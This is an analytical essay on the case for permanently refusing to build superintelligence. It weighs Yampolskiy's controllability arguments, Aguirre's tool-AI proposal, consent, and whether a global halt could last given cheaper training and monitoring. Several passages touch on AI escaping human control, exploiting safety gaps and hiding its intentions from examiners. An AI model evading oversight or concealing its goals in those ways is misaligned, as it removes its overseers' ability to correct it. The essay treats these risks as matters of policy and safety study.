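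There are four main arguments for never building superintelligence. The first is that nobody can show it is safe enough to justify a step humanity can't reverse. The second is that safer technologies could provide most of the benefits. The third is that a human future without superintelligence would be good enough, or good in a way that superintelligence would spoil. The fourth is that no company or government may risk the lives of people who haven't agreed to it. Each argument is independent of the others, but some are better arguments for waiting than for refusing forever.

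### Safety that nobody can prove

Yampolskiy compares a superintelligence that stays under control to a perpetual motion machine. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out his reasoning premise by premise. Keeping a superintelligence safe is like writing the most complex program in history without a bug, then keeping it bug-free for a century or more while it rewrites itself and hostile people attack it. Nobody has done this with any complex program. Formal verification, which uses mathematics to check that a program does what it should, can approach certainty but never reach it. A program that modifies itself could also store parts of its code somewhere the check doesn't cover. Companies can recover from most security failures, but humanity could not recover if a failure of this kind caused its extinction.

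*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) concludes that the best we can hope for is "Safer AI", and that this is not enough when humanity's existence is at stake. This conclusion depends on both the claim that perfect safety is impossible and the claim that anything less is unacceptable.

Many people accept that perfect safety is impossible, and Yampolskiy says some colleagues tell him it's obvious because no software is completely safe. But the comparison with perpetual motion is too strong. Conservation of energy rules out a whole class of such machines in advance, while we know of no law of nature that rules out a mind that stays benevolent. The Great Simplification podcast's producers go further than the evidence when they call safe superintelligence a "mathematical impossibility" in the notes to *Don’t Build Gods*. In a passage quoted in the 2020 paper, Yudkowsky objects that calling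 friendly AI impossible is a claim about every possible design for a mind, including human minds, some of which are nice and wish they were nicer. A single counterexample would refute it. Yampolskiy accepts that a simple tic-tac-toe program can be fully verified, so people can prove some programs safe. The question is whether any useful superintelligence could be one of them.

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) also offers a proof that nobody can consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than people, even if they know its final goals. The argument is roughly that anyone who could predict every move of a much better chess player could play just as well. This makes testing difficult. A developer can check that a flight-booking tool never picks a flight that leaves after the traveller needs to arrive, but can't list in advance everything to check in a system that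 discovers new physics.

But we can often predict a result without predicting the steps. An amateur playing against a chess program can't predict its next move but can still be confident of losing. Similarly, if developers knew that a superintelligence's goal was to benefit people, they would have some reason to expect a good result. The unpredictability proof therefore adds less than it seems to, because most of the difficulty is in finding out what the AI's goals are.

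The claim that only perfect safety is acceptable is harder to defend. Suppose the first superintelligence carries a 1% risk of disaster and each new generation carries a tenth of the risk of the one before. The total risk then never exceeds about 1.1%, however many generations follow. That rate of improvement may be far too hopeful, but a proof that the risk can never be zero doesn't rule it out. Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of AI safety, made a similar point when he told the philosopher Tamlyn Hunt that there is no "perfect" in the real world, only "good enough" and "not good enough". Hunt reports the exchange in Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*.

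Hunt replies that a superintelligence would exploit any hole, however small. In ordinary engineering, a bridge with a tiny flaw may stand for a century because nobody is looking for the flaw, but an intelligent opponent would look for it. However, Hunt's reply assumes that the AI is an opponent, which again depends on its goals.

Building superintelligence may be irreversible, while humanity can always change its mind about not building it. That is a good reason to set a very high standard for building it and to wait until someone meets that standard. It is a reason to refuse forever only if no amount of research could meet the standard. Yampolskiy believes that none could, but he has sometimes been less absolute. He told Hunt that safety research might raise the chance of controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%. If research can double the chance once, it is hard to be sure it could never do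 so again.

### Would good goals be enough?

Most of this would matter less if someone solved alignment, but Klotz (2026) argues in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that even a well-aligned general intelligence might endanger itself and us, because the ability to change the world tends to exceed the ability to foresee the consequences. The knowledge of biology that helps cure diseases can also help create new ones, and good intentions don't remove that danger.

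The evidence comes from evolution. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years and cyanobacteria for at least 2.7 billion, without anything like general intelligence. Our species has existed for about 300,000 years and can already destroy itself. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, the survivors tended to be small animals that could eat many things and shelter in burrows or water. Palaeontologists don't list intelligence among the traits that saved them. Mammals with larger brains are also at higher risk of extinction today, because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters.

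Klotz calls this evidence "suggestive, not conclusive", but it may be weaker than that. It compares one species with whole lineages. The horseshoe crabs of 450 million years ago were different species from those alive now, and our own lineage, the mammals, also survived the asteroid. No animal at the time could have seen the asteroid coming or deflected it, so the impact tells us little about the kind of intelligence in question, as Klotz concedes. Long pregnancies are irrelevant to software that can copy itself. It is also unclear whether only intelligent life endangers itself. Cyanobacteria filled the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life around them, and some geologists think this helped cause an ice age that nearly froze the planet.

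The paper's best evidence is that humans have built nuclear weapons and may soon be able to engineer terrible pandemics, which is worrying even without the fossil record. But this evidence also makes refusing superintelligence look less safe. A humanity that refused would still be generally intelligent, so it would still be in danger if general intelligence tends to destroy those who have it. Klotz replies that another general intelligence could add to the danger and speed it up. That is plausible, but we can't learn from the history of life whether it would add more danger than it removed.

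Klotz recommends requiring developers to show that the risks of AGI are manageable, instead of requiring critics to show that they aren't, but doesn't conclude that anyone should prohibit AGI. Klotz adds that if the AIs were conscious, creating them might wrong them as well, by giving them a trait that made it hard for their kind to last.

### Aguirre's proposal to build tools instead

Refusing to build superintelligence would be much easier if people could get most of what they want from something safer. The most detailed proposal for such an alternative comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

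Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, defines AGI as the combination of three properties:

- Autonomy: it can act independently.
- Generality: it can do many kinds of task and adapt to new ones.
- Intelligence: it is highly competent at cognitive tasks.

Full AGI has all three at or above the level of top human experts, and superintelligence goes further. Aguirre thinks the combination makes people so effective that a machine with it can replace them altogether. He advises building AI that lacks at least one of the three.

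AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, is highly capable but narrow. A bot that bids in online auctions is autonomous, but it is neither general nor especially clever. Systems with two of these properties are more useful and need more care. For example, a self-driving car acts independently on a fairly narrow task, and a very knowledgeable system might answer questions on any subject but take no action. Aguirre compares tools to a chainsaw, which can hurt people but isn't dangerous in the way a pet tiger is.

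Aguirre claims that tools could give us almost everything we want from AI. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed only about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. Yampolskiy also uses protein folding as his example of what to build. Such a tool doesn't do unrelated tasks like driving cars, and a human scientist decides what to do with its results. Aguirre points out that the world already has physicists and biologists, so better tools could speed up their research without replacing them. People could also combine several limited systems into a more powerful one, as long as they could follow what each part was doing. Where a tool has to act by itself, Aguirre wants its makers to state the probability that it will exceed its limits and justify that number, as engineers do in other industries where failures kill people.

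AlphaFold is good evidence that a narrow system can solve a hard, well-defined problem, but many important problems are less well defined. Aguirre notes that driving looks like a narrow task but takes extensive knowledge of the world to do reliably enough for public roads. The same may be true of running a clinical trial or negotiating a peace treaty.

### Tools that turn into agents

It may also be hard to keep a capable tool from becoming an agent. If a system only answers questions, someone can still write a short program that prompts it for the next step, carries out the answer, reports the result and repeats. The system still only answers questions, but together with the program it pursues a goal. As Nielsen noted, the market rewards this kind of autonomy.

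Aguirre acknowledges in a note that pushing hard on any one of the three properties tends to increase the others, and that it may be especially hard to make a very general and capable system that nobody can easily turn into an autonomous one. He suggests training systems to be bad at planning, or building "oracles" that avoid answering questions about what to do. Either restriction would make the tools less useful, so a developer that skipped it would have an advantage. This is why his proposal relies on legal liability and limits on computing power as well as good design.

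Aguirre's answer to whether people could manage the tools themselves is a "clear...maybe". He thinks they probably could, at least while the tools stayed about as powerful as the best systems of March 2025. AI companies have since gone well beyond that level, and they now sell agents as well as tools. His distinction between the two still makes sense, but the industry has been moving towards agents, which he warned about.

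### Does Aguirre mean never?

Aguirre argues that humanity must "close the Gates" to AGI and superintelligence until demanding conditions are met. He says people may eventually choose to build more powerful systems, once they have the scientific understanding and the institutions to do it safely. He thinks humanity as a whole should make that decision, after a meaningful global discussion and with strong guarantees of safety.

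Aguirre's conditions are in some tension with the rest of his essay. He calls the kind of superhuman AI that companies are pursuing "inherently uncontrollable". If that is true of all superintelligence, no one will ever be able to guarantee control. But he also allows that people might one day decide to let machines run the world, if they could convince themselves that the machines would do it better and treat us well. They would then be trusting the machines instead of controlling them. Aguirre would therefore let humanity decide later to build superintelligence, which Yampolskiy's permanent ban would rule out.

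### Slower routes to the same benefits

Systems with roughly human abilities are a middle course between narrow tools and superintelligence. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* argues that these systems could be valuable enough to justify some risk, because they could take over dangerous work and drudgery. It argues that the case for going further is weaker, because intelligence has many dimensions and animals with very different minds do well in their own surroundings, so it isn't obvious that we need more of every kind of intelligence to reduce poverty. The paper's low assessment of language models is out of date, but it is right that people who promise enormous benefits from superintelligence seldom explain how it would produce them.

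A million copies of a human-level system, each thinking 100 times faster than a person, would do 100 million years' worth of human thinking in a year. Anyone who wants the benefits of human-level AI without superintelligence therefore has to limit the number and speed of the copies as well as the ability of each one.

The other possibility is enhanced or emulated human minds. Many people would trust an enhanced person more than an alien mind, because we have long experience of human motives. But we don't know how much of a brain we would have to copy. If only an exact replica would work, emulation is far beyond present science.

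Yampolskiy's own argument also gives us reason to worry about enhanced people. He says that humanity has never created a safe human, since employees still steal and spouses still cheat despite morals, laws and lie detectors. We cope because people have roughly equal power, so a group can restrain an individual. Someone who thought a thousand times faster than everyone else would end that equality. Anyone who rejects superintelligence because nobody can prove it safe should probably reject radical enhancement for the same reason, which would leave fewer of the benefits achievable.

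All of these routes would probably be slower than a superintelligence that goes well, and people would die because of the delay. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent a tenth of those deaths, and tools took ten years longer to do the same, about 60 million more people would die. Aguirre admits that cures will take longer and calls this "a real cost". He answers that new medicines would be little use to a civilisation that AI had helped to destroy, and that if people wait until superintelligence is safe, almost everyone will still enjoy the benefits. He must be counting people who aren't born yet, since many of those alive now would die during the wait. A permanent refusal would also give up whatever tools could never achieve, so his answer supports a long delay better than it supports never building superintelligence.

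### Is an ordinary human future good enough?

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum who signs as H.F. argued that the best way to stop a hostile AI is never to invent it. H.F. asked why people can't accept the human condition as it was before anyone took the idea of machines smarter than humans seriously. H.F. imagined a world that lasts more than 10,000 years, in which nobody builds AGI, narrow AI never gets much better, and everyone grows up, ages and dies within about a century. Most people would find this life familiar, and many who have lived it were glad to be alive.

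This defends a much poorer future than Aguirre's, since it gives up most of the tools as well. In January 2024 H.F. added a note saying that permanently stalling technological progress no longer seemed realistic, but didn't say that such a world would be bad.

Some people think a future without superintelligence would be a better kind of future because humans would still run it. *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, describes a chief executive whose AI repeatedly gives good advice, until the executive does little except click "yes, go ahead". Nobody has seized power and the company may be thriving, but a person no longer makes the decisions. If the same thing happened in laboratories, parliaments and studios, people might be healthy and rich in a world they no longer ran. Making the AI kinder or more competent wouldn't solve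 this, and greater competence might make it worse.

In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Dangers of Superintelligent AI*, Yampolskiy calls a related danger "ikigai risk", after a Japanese word for what makes life worth living, and says it isn't obvious what people would have to contribute once machines could do every job. But he doesn't seem to find this very frightening. In 2026 he pointed to retired people, who socialise and go fishing, and said that virtual worlds would offer plenty to do. His case for a permanent ban rests on the problem of controlling superintelligence. He doesn't object to much longer lives, and mocks people who say they would be bored by them.

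One reply is that people still enjoy chess although computers play it better, and a superintelligence could leave many other activities to humans too. This reply is more convincing for games than for medicine. A doctor who knows that the machine makes better diagnoses can't ignore it for the sake of personal fulfilment when a patient's life is at stake. So the worry is reasonable for work that matters because other people depend on it. But the patient would probably put survival ahead of the doctor's fulfilment. Anyone who would keep the doctor's judgement central even if more patients died needs to say how many extra deaths they would accept.

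The argument that an ordinary human future is good enough also depends on that future lasting. To have a 90% chance of surviving for 10,000 years, humanity would have to keep its average extinction risk to about 0.001% a year. In H.F.'s world, people would face engineered pandemics and nuclear weapons without better AI to help defend against them. Aguirre's version looks safer because people could use AI tools to develop vaccines and secure their computers, though others could use such tools to attack. A satisfying way of life is a good reason not to gamble on a better one, but only if continuing it isn't also very risky.

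### Who agreed to this?

A surgeon may not perform a dangerous operation without the patient's consent, even if the odds are good and the surgeon is convinced it would give the patient a much better life. A company that builds superintelligence would similarly be imposing a risk on eight billion people without their consent. This objection doesn't depend on the exact level of risk, so it can persuade people who disagree with Yampolskiy about whether control is possible.

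*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, found that the public is the most vulnerable to AI's dangers, while the experts gave most of the responsibility for preventing them to developers and governments. The study notes that this gap between who is at risk and who is responsible is normal, since passengers don't design aeroplanes and patients don't manufacture drugs. But those industries have mandatory standards, enforcement and rules about who pays for harm. For AI such protections are new or missing, so those who might suffer have little recourse. No compensation is possible for extinction, so only protections that work beforehand would be any use.

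Other countries would also bear risks they hadn't accepted. Aguirre argues that no existing institution could develop superintelligence without inviting attack, because the AI would threaten its owner's rivals if it were under control and everyone if it weren't. Some of those rivals have nuclear weapons, so people could die in a war over superintelligence before anyone finished building it.

Refusing to build superintelligence also imposes consequences on people who haven't agreed to them. Someone dying of an incurable disease might gladly accept a substantial risk for a chance of a cure, and a ban would take that chance away. If everyone had a veto, any one person could block a ban as well as the building of superintelligence.

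Building superintelligence is a somewhat worse imposition than banning it, because a failed launch kills healthy people who wanted no part in it, while a ban leaves dying people with the disease they already had. We already forbid experiments that might start a pandemic, even when the researchers and their patients are willing, because other people would be at risk too. This makes not building the reasonable default. But that default becomes less reasonable as the risk to bystanders falls, and the argument gives no reason to stop people who have agreed through some fair procedure to go ahead. The argument from consent therefore supports a ban that lasts until people agree to build much better than it supports a permanent one.

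The public seems to hold a similar view. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites a Future of Life Institute poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. That is strong evidence against going ahead now, but it doesn't show support for a permanent ban. The poll also covers only one country, and most of the people at risk live elsewhere.

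### Never, or not yet

Very few of the best-known opponents of superintelligence want to give it up forever. The institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. About 68,000 people had signed it by late 2025, according to *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026). MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades. Malo Bourgon of MIRI told the podcast Clearer Thinking that it would be great to build a superintelligence at some point.

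| Who | What they want | What would end the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy, in The Great Simplification | A permanent ban on general superintelligence, with narrow tools allowed | Nothing |
| H.F., before the 2024 note | Acceptance of ordinary human life, without AGI or much better narrow AI | Nothing stated |
| Aguirre | No full AGI or superintelligence, but powerful tools | Strong safety guarantees and a global decision |
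| Signatories of the 2025 statement | A prohibition on superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| MIRI, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | An international agreement to postpone superintelligence | Adequate measures against the danger |
| Hunt, in Scientific American | A worldwide pause in frontier AI development | A collective debate about safety |
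| Klotz | No ban, but a burden of proof on developers | Evidence from developers that the risks are manageable |

Hunt's place in the table is odd because he says the control problem has no solution, which is a reason to stop for good, yet he asks only for a pause while people discuss it. Yampolskiy has also asked at times for a pause until someone solves control. If he is right that nobody can, that pause would never end, and it would amount to the ban he now wants. Yampolskiy and the people who favour a conditional halt therefore disagree less about what to do this year than about whether further research could ever lead to a solution.

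## Whether a halt could become permanent

A halt on AI development could last far longer than its supporters intend and still only delay superintelligence, because a later generation could lift it. For superintelligence never to be built, every generation would have to keep the halt in place, or humanity would have to lose the ability to end it.

Never building superintelligence is a much stronger condition than building it very late. Suppose a halt has a 10% chance of ending in any given decade, because a government breaks it, voters tire of it or scientists meet its conditions. It has about a 35% chance of lasting a century, but less than a 1 in 30,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. If the chance of ending is only 1% a decade, the halt has about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting ten thousand. A halt has a real chance of lasting forever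 only if it gets harder and harder to end, or if a disaster strikes before it ends.

### Three routes to a long halt

Matthew Barnett's 2023 essay, *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, gives a 10% to 50% chance that society will impose legal restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed, predictable end. He defines advanced AI as AI that can cheaply automate nearly all human intellectual work, a level that may fall short of superintelligence. His estimate includes restrictions that eventually end, so it is not the probability of a permanent halt.

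He describes three ways a halt could become permanent. Governments could ban advanced AI indefinitely from the start because they feared the technology, as many did with human cloning. They could impose a temporary halt and then extend it. Or regulators could keep tightening the rules until building advanced AI was practically impossible, even if it was still legal.

Matthew Barnett thinks governments would tend to extend a temporary halt by default. If companies had to prove that a system was safe, he doubts they could do it within decades, because many people worry most about an AI that hides its intentions even under close examination. People who fear for their jobs or like things as they are might also take over the cause and keep the halt going. The point about proof depends on the standard that a law sets. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence asks for broad scientific consensus,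 which is hard to reach but easier than proof.

His other reason is that chips would pile up during the halt. When it ended, developers could use them all at once, and AI might improve almost overnight. A longer halt would mean a bigger jump, so people might become more afraid of ending it each year. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a report on expert forecasts, lists both this build-up and the risk of permanence among the objections to a moratorium on digital minds. But unused chips also make breaking the halt more profitable, so the build-up could just as easily shorten it. Governments could also reduce the jump by lifting restrictions gradually. Barnett and Scher propose something like this, with a list of permitted AI activities that grows as understanding improves.

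### The historical cases

The essay sorts past moratoria into those that people quickly lifted and those that became lasting bans. Three cases fall fairly clearly into the first group. In 1974, biologists stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The following year, they agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California, and went back to work. In 2014, the US government paused funding for certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, and it lifted the pause in 2017. In 2013, US regulators told the company 23andMe to stop selling health reports based on its genetic tests, and they began allowing some of the reports again in 2015. In each case, the people who wanted to resume could point to specific precautions.

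Nuclear testing is a weaker example of a lasting ban than the essay suggests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958, and the essay describes a 1963 treaty as turning that moratorium into law. But the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and soon exploded the largest bomb in history, and the United States also resumed that September. The 1963 treaty then banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but let countries test underground, so they went on developing new weapons. France and China didn't sign it and tested above ground, in China's case until 1980. The treaty has lasted more than 60 years partly because countries could still test underground, whereas a permanent ban on superintelligence would have to block every way of building it.

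Human cloning supports the conclusion better. Many countries ban it, and nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned baby. Similar restrictions on editing embryos' genes have mostly held too, though in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins and later went to prison for it. However, few people want to clone themselves, and a country that allowed cloning wouldn't become richer or stronger than its neighbours.

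Germany's nuclear power policy is the clearest case of a temporary halt that became permanent. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the government ordered the country's oldest reactors shut for three months. They never restarted, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. But the halt revived an old plan, because an earlier government had agreed to phase out nuclear power about a decade before Fukushima. Germany could also get its electricity from other sources, and it could not stop France from running reactors or China from building them.

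Matthew Barnett's example for his third route is nuclear power in the United States, where capacity has stayed roughly flat since 1990, partly because regulators could keep adding restrictions. Cheap natural gas and construction overruns also contributed, though two new reactors opened in Georgia in 2023 and 2024. The US case is good evidence that regulation can slow an industry for decades without banning it.

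The German and cloning cases support the claim that a halt can outlast its original purpose or last for decades. None of the cases involves a worldwide halt to something that would make a country much richer if it cheated. All of them are also too recent to be much evidence about whether a halt could last for centuries.

### Cheap training and worldwide surveillance

A lasting ban has to keep working as AI gets cheaper to build. Matthew Barnett suggests that about 10²⁴ calculations might eventually be enough to train an AI with human-level abilities, computing that cost around $1 million in 2023. Governments could try to make chips more expensive, but the price of computing has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. Even if an international ban made chips eleven times as expensive to produce, continued progress could cancel the increase in seven to ten years.

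Better training methods reduce the cost much faster. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, finds that developers need several times less computing each year to train a model with the same abilities, but warns against trusting the exact numbers. MIRI's Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The high figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which looks at how quickly developers match abilities that another model already has. That kind of progress might slow if nobody were building more capable models for others to match.

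Even the low figure is a problem for a ban that relies on monitoring large groups of chips. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would allow people to keep up to 16 high-end AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Suppose 16 chips were slightly too few to train a dangerous AI. If methods became three times as efficient each year, one chip would be enough in about two and a half years. With a 60-fold gain each year, it would take about eight months. The draft accepts that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if methods kept improving, and that monitoring them might be impossible.

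Epoch AI also found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). In January 2025, a model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model could do it for 0.04 cents. The decline slows with time, from about 75-fold a year when a score is first reached to about 5-fold two years later. The rate also varies by task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of about 3-fold and 25-fold a year for two mathematics benchmarks.

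But this is the cost of running an already trained model, which can fall while the cost of training rises. A company might spend more on training to make a small model that is cheap to run, or it might cut its prices because of competition. We therefore can't use the 13-fold figure to estimate how soon a small group could train a dangerous AI in secret. It is more relevant to what happens after someone has trained one. Peter Barnett notes that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few, so stopping people from using it is much harder than stopping them from building it.

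Supporters of a permanent ban therefore seem to face a dilemma. They could stop technical progress in general, so that chips and methods never became good enough to make dangerous AI easy to build, but humanity would then lose many of the safer tools that Aguirre hopes will provide most of AI's benefits. Or they could let progress continue and monitor how people everywhere use their computers, more closely each year.

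Matthew Barnett suspects that only a global police state could sustain a halt for more than a few decades, though he calls this conclusion uncertain. He points out that governments can't get rid of tax havens, which cost them a lot of money, and that a country that broke an AI ban might gain far more than a tax haven does. To show what enforcement might involve, he quotes a scenario by Bostrom in which everyone must wear a "freedom tag" around the neck. Its cameras and microphones record constantly, computers look for suspicious behaviour, and officers review what they flag. The effects could also outlast the halt. East Germans are still more likely than West Germans to vote for socialist politicians, decades after reunification.

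Matthew Barnett assumes that small-scale work produces most improvements in training methods, so governments would have to police ordinary research and speech to stop it. But *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that developing and testing new methods takes computing power, sometimes a great deal. Limits on computing might therefore slow the progress that would otherwise undermine those limits. MIRI's draft also estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research, so inspectors could interview them without watching everybody else.

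This middle course could plausibly work for a few decades, but it seems much less likely to make a ban permanent. Tracking a few thousand human researchers would be pointless if AIs could do the research themselves, and someone might find an entirely different way to build AI that needs far less computing. A permanent ban would have to anticipate every such discovery, including those made by accident during other work.

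The dilemma also makes a permanent ban less likely. One reader replied to Matthew Barnett that people and governments would almost certainly drop a halt before accepting totalitarianism. Barnett answered that totalitarian governments were very influential in the last century and that about a quarter of the world's people live in closed autocracies. That is a good reason not to dismiss totalitarianism as too strange to worry about. But a permanent ban needs totalitarian control almost everywhere at once, and most countries would have to accept it to avoid a danger they had never experienced.

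If narrow AI systems could monitor every computer at little cost and without human officers, governments would need fewer people to cooperate to enforce a ban, and the public might notice the surveillance less. How long a ban could last depends partly on whether monitoring improves faster than methods for building dangerous AI in secret.

### How long rivals could keep an agreement

A halt might break down long before anyone had to choose between these options. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models an agreement between two countries, one of them six months ahead in AI. Each is better off if both stop, but each could gain by secretly continuing. The agreement can hold only if the countries can afford enough monitoring to deter cheating, and they need more monitoring when they have less time to respond.

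At the start of the halt, the trailing country would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. But both countries keep adding computing power, which Gan assumes doubles every six months, so after two years the trailing country would need less than six months. In the main example, the agreement stops being worthwhile for at least one side after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable.

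Gan says the numbers are illustrative, and they depend on assumed values for what each country stands to gain. A treaty that also restricted chip production would presumably last longer. But the model gives good reason to doubt that a halt would continue on its own. The chips that might make people afraid to end it also leave them less time to respond to cheating.

MIRI's draft treaty says that an agreement may not last as long as it needs to, and that leaders might weigh the risk of someone else's secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. If they abandoned it, the halt would end in a race, and superintelligence would arrive later but perhaps no more safely than it would have without the halt.

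### How likely is "never"?

In a 2023 interview reproduced in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, Bostrom said that humanity might never develop AI, a situation he called a "permafrost". He suggested that AI could become so stigmatized that nobody dared to say anything positive about it. Governments could then use existing AI tools for surveillance, propaganda and censorship to lock in the orthodoxy of the time. He thought this unlikely, but warned that a permanent ban might follow within a few years if attitudes kept changing as fast as they had over the previous year.

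Bensinger replied that underreaction was "hugely more likely, and hugely more costly". He expects some overreaction in most futures where humanity survives, because people seldom get things exactly right, but he expects it to be a delay. He is therefore mainly comparing recklessness with waiting too long, which doesn't imply that a permanent halt would be a small loss.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote the commentary, mostly agrees with Bensinger and puts the chance that AGI is never built at 1% to 10%. He thinks Bostrom overestimates how easily societies get stuck in one state.

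History gives Mowshowitz some support. From the 1630s, Japan's rulers kept out most foreigners and much foreign technology. The policy lasted more than two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853 and outside pressure ended it. A worldwide halt would leave no outsiders to end it, so it could last longer than any national policy has. But it would be harder to establish, because every country capable of building AI would have to join or submit.

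Mowshowitz's estimate is for a permanent halt, whereas Matthew Barnett's much higher 10% to 50% is for a halt lasting more than ten years. If, for example, there is a 30% chance of a halt that long, and a tenth of such halts never end, the chance of a permanent one is 3%. Barnett doesn't find permanence very plausible either. He imagines it happening under a stable world government whose citizens come to see technological stagnation as natural over the centuries, until some disaster kills everyone or people evolve into a different species.

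Events since 2023 haven't settled the dispute, because concern about AI and investment in it have both grown. Legislators have proposed bans, but AI companies continue to build more capable models. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* mentions that Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Peter Barnett expects companies to gain political influence as they grow, and people to depend more on AI at work and in their personal lives. Both would make a halt harder to start. The chance of a permanent halt currently seems low, perhaps a few per cent, but nobody can reliably estimate the chance of something that would take thousands of years to confirm.

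### Can humanity change its mind?

A good argument for waiting is that humanity can usually change its mind later, whereas it couldn't take power back from a misaligned superintelligence. But this applies to humanity as a whole. People who die during the halt can't benefit from a later decision to build, and their loss is permanent. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette. If the surgeon postpones the operation, the patient may die before having it. After a halt of 80 years, humanity could still choose to build superintelligence, but nearly everyone now alive would have died.

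Humanity as a whole could also lose the option. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that delay gives people more time to work on alignment, but also more time for other technologies such as synthetic biology to cause a catastrophe. Suppose that in each decade there is a small chance *l* that humanity lifts the halt and a small chance *r* that something wipes humanity out first. The chance that extinction comes first is then roughly

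r / (r + l).

If *r* is 1% and *l* is 10%, this is about 9%. If *l* is also 1%, it is about 50%. A halt that people can easily lift is therefore much closer to being reversible than one that they can't, even when the outside dangers are the same. (Extinction during a halt isn't permanent non-development in the strict sense, since nobody survives, but superintelligence never gets built.)

A collapse of civilisation would be less final than extinction. The survivors might rebuild with the help of books and scrap metal, although earlier generations would have used up the coal and oil that were easiest to reach. If they recovered, they could face the decision about superintelligence again, perhaps thousands of years later and with little memory of why their ancestors had refused.

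Tyranny is the hardest case for the reversibility argument, because the halt itself might cause it. Officials with the power to inspect every computer could use that power against their opponents, and they would have a personal reason to insist that the danger hadn't passed. Citizens might want to lift the halt but be unable to. A halt could last forever only if it became harder to end over time, and this is one way that could happen.

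In its draft treaty, MIRI acknowledges that governments could abuse chip tracking and the monitoring of researchers, but argues that the present course is more dangerous. If a company builds an aligned superintelligence with little public oversight, perhaps one to ten people would control it, and they might have more power than any government in history. To limit the danger from a halt, MIRI suggests narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. These safeguards are more credible for a halt of 20 years than for one of 500, since each new government could weaken them.

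A tyranny without superintelligence would also probably be easier to overthrow than one that had it. Its rulers would grow old, its soldiers could refuse orders, and its officials could quarrel over who should rule next. A superintelligence that obeyed the rulers could remove most of these weaknesses. Capable surveillance tools could remove some of them too, so under a halt that didn't restrict the use of such tools, a tyranny might not stay easier to overthrow for long.

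The decision not to halt can be irreversible as well. Some developments could stop governments from restraining AI later, and Peter Barnett sorts these by how hard they would be to undo. Governments could reverse the growth of AI companies' political influence, and could persuade countries to accept inspections they had refused. It would be difficult to recover chips that had spread around the world untracked. It would be almost impossible to make people forget a more efficient training method, or to verify that a developer had deleted every copy of a dangerous model. He adds that nobody knows where the points of no return are, so governments may recognise one only after they have passed it.

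He therefore recommends starting now to track chips and develop ways to monitor them, even if governments never use these tools for a halt. That would keep the option of a halt open for longer. It would also give future governments many of the tools they would need to make a halt last, so anyone who shares Matthew Barnett's fears has reason to care who controls those tools and what else they can do with them.

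## Weighing the two outcomes for people alive today

On a person-affecting view, the choice depends on how many years a successful superintelligence could add to the lives of people alive today and how many a failed one would take away. Bostrom makes this comparison in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and finds that launching is often worth a very high risk of killing everyone. The acceptable risk is much lower under some of his own variations, and economists who start from different assumptions have put it tens of thousands of times lower.

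### Surgery or Russian roulette?

In 2023, Hunt and Yampolskiy published an article called "Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette". Someone who survives Russian roulette is no better off than before. Bostrom instead compares building superintelligence to a bypass operation for a patient with advanced heart disease. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing risk of dying each day. The operation carries a much higher risk of death on the day, but it could give the patient many more years in better health. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it, since disease, ageing and other causes already kill about 170,000 people a day.

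The surgery comparison is fairer about what people could gain, but it exaggerates the urgency. The heart patient has months left, while the average person has about 40 years, which leaves much more time to find a safer way to build superintelligence. The patient also agrees to the operation, and the patient's family lives on if it fails. A failed launch of superintelligence would kill the family too and prevent any later generations. A calculation of life expectancy can allow for urgency, but it leaves out consent and people who haven't been born.

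### Now or never

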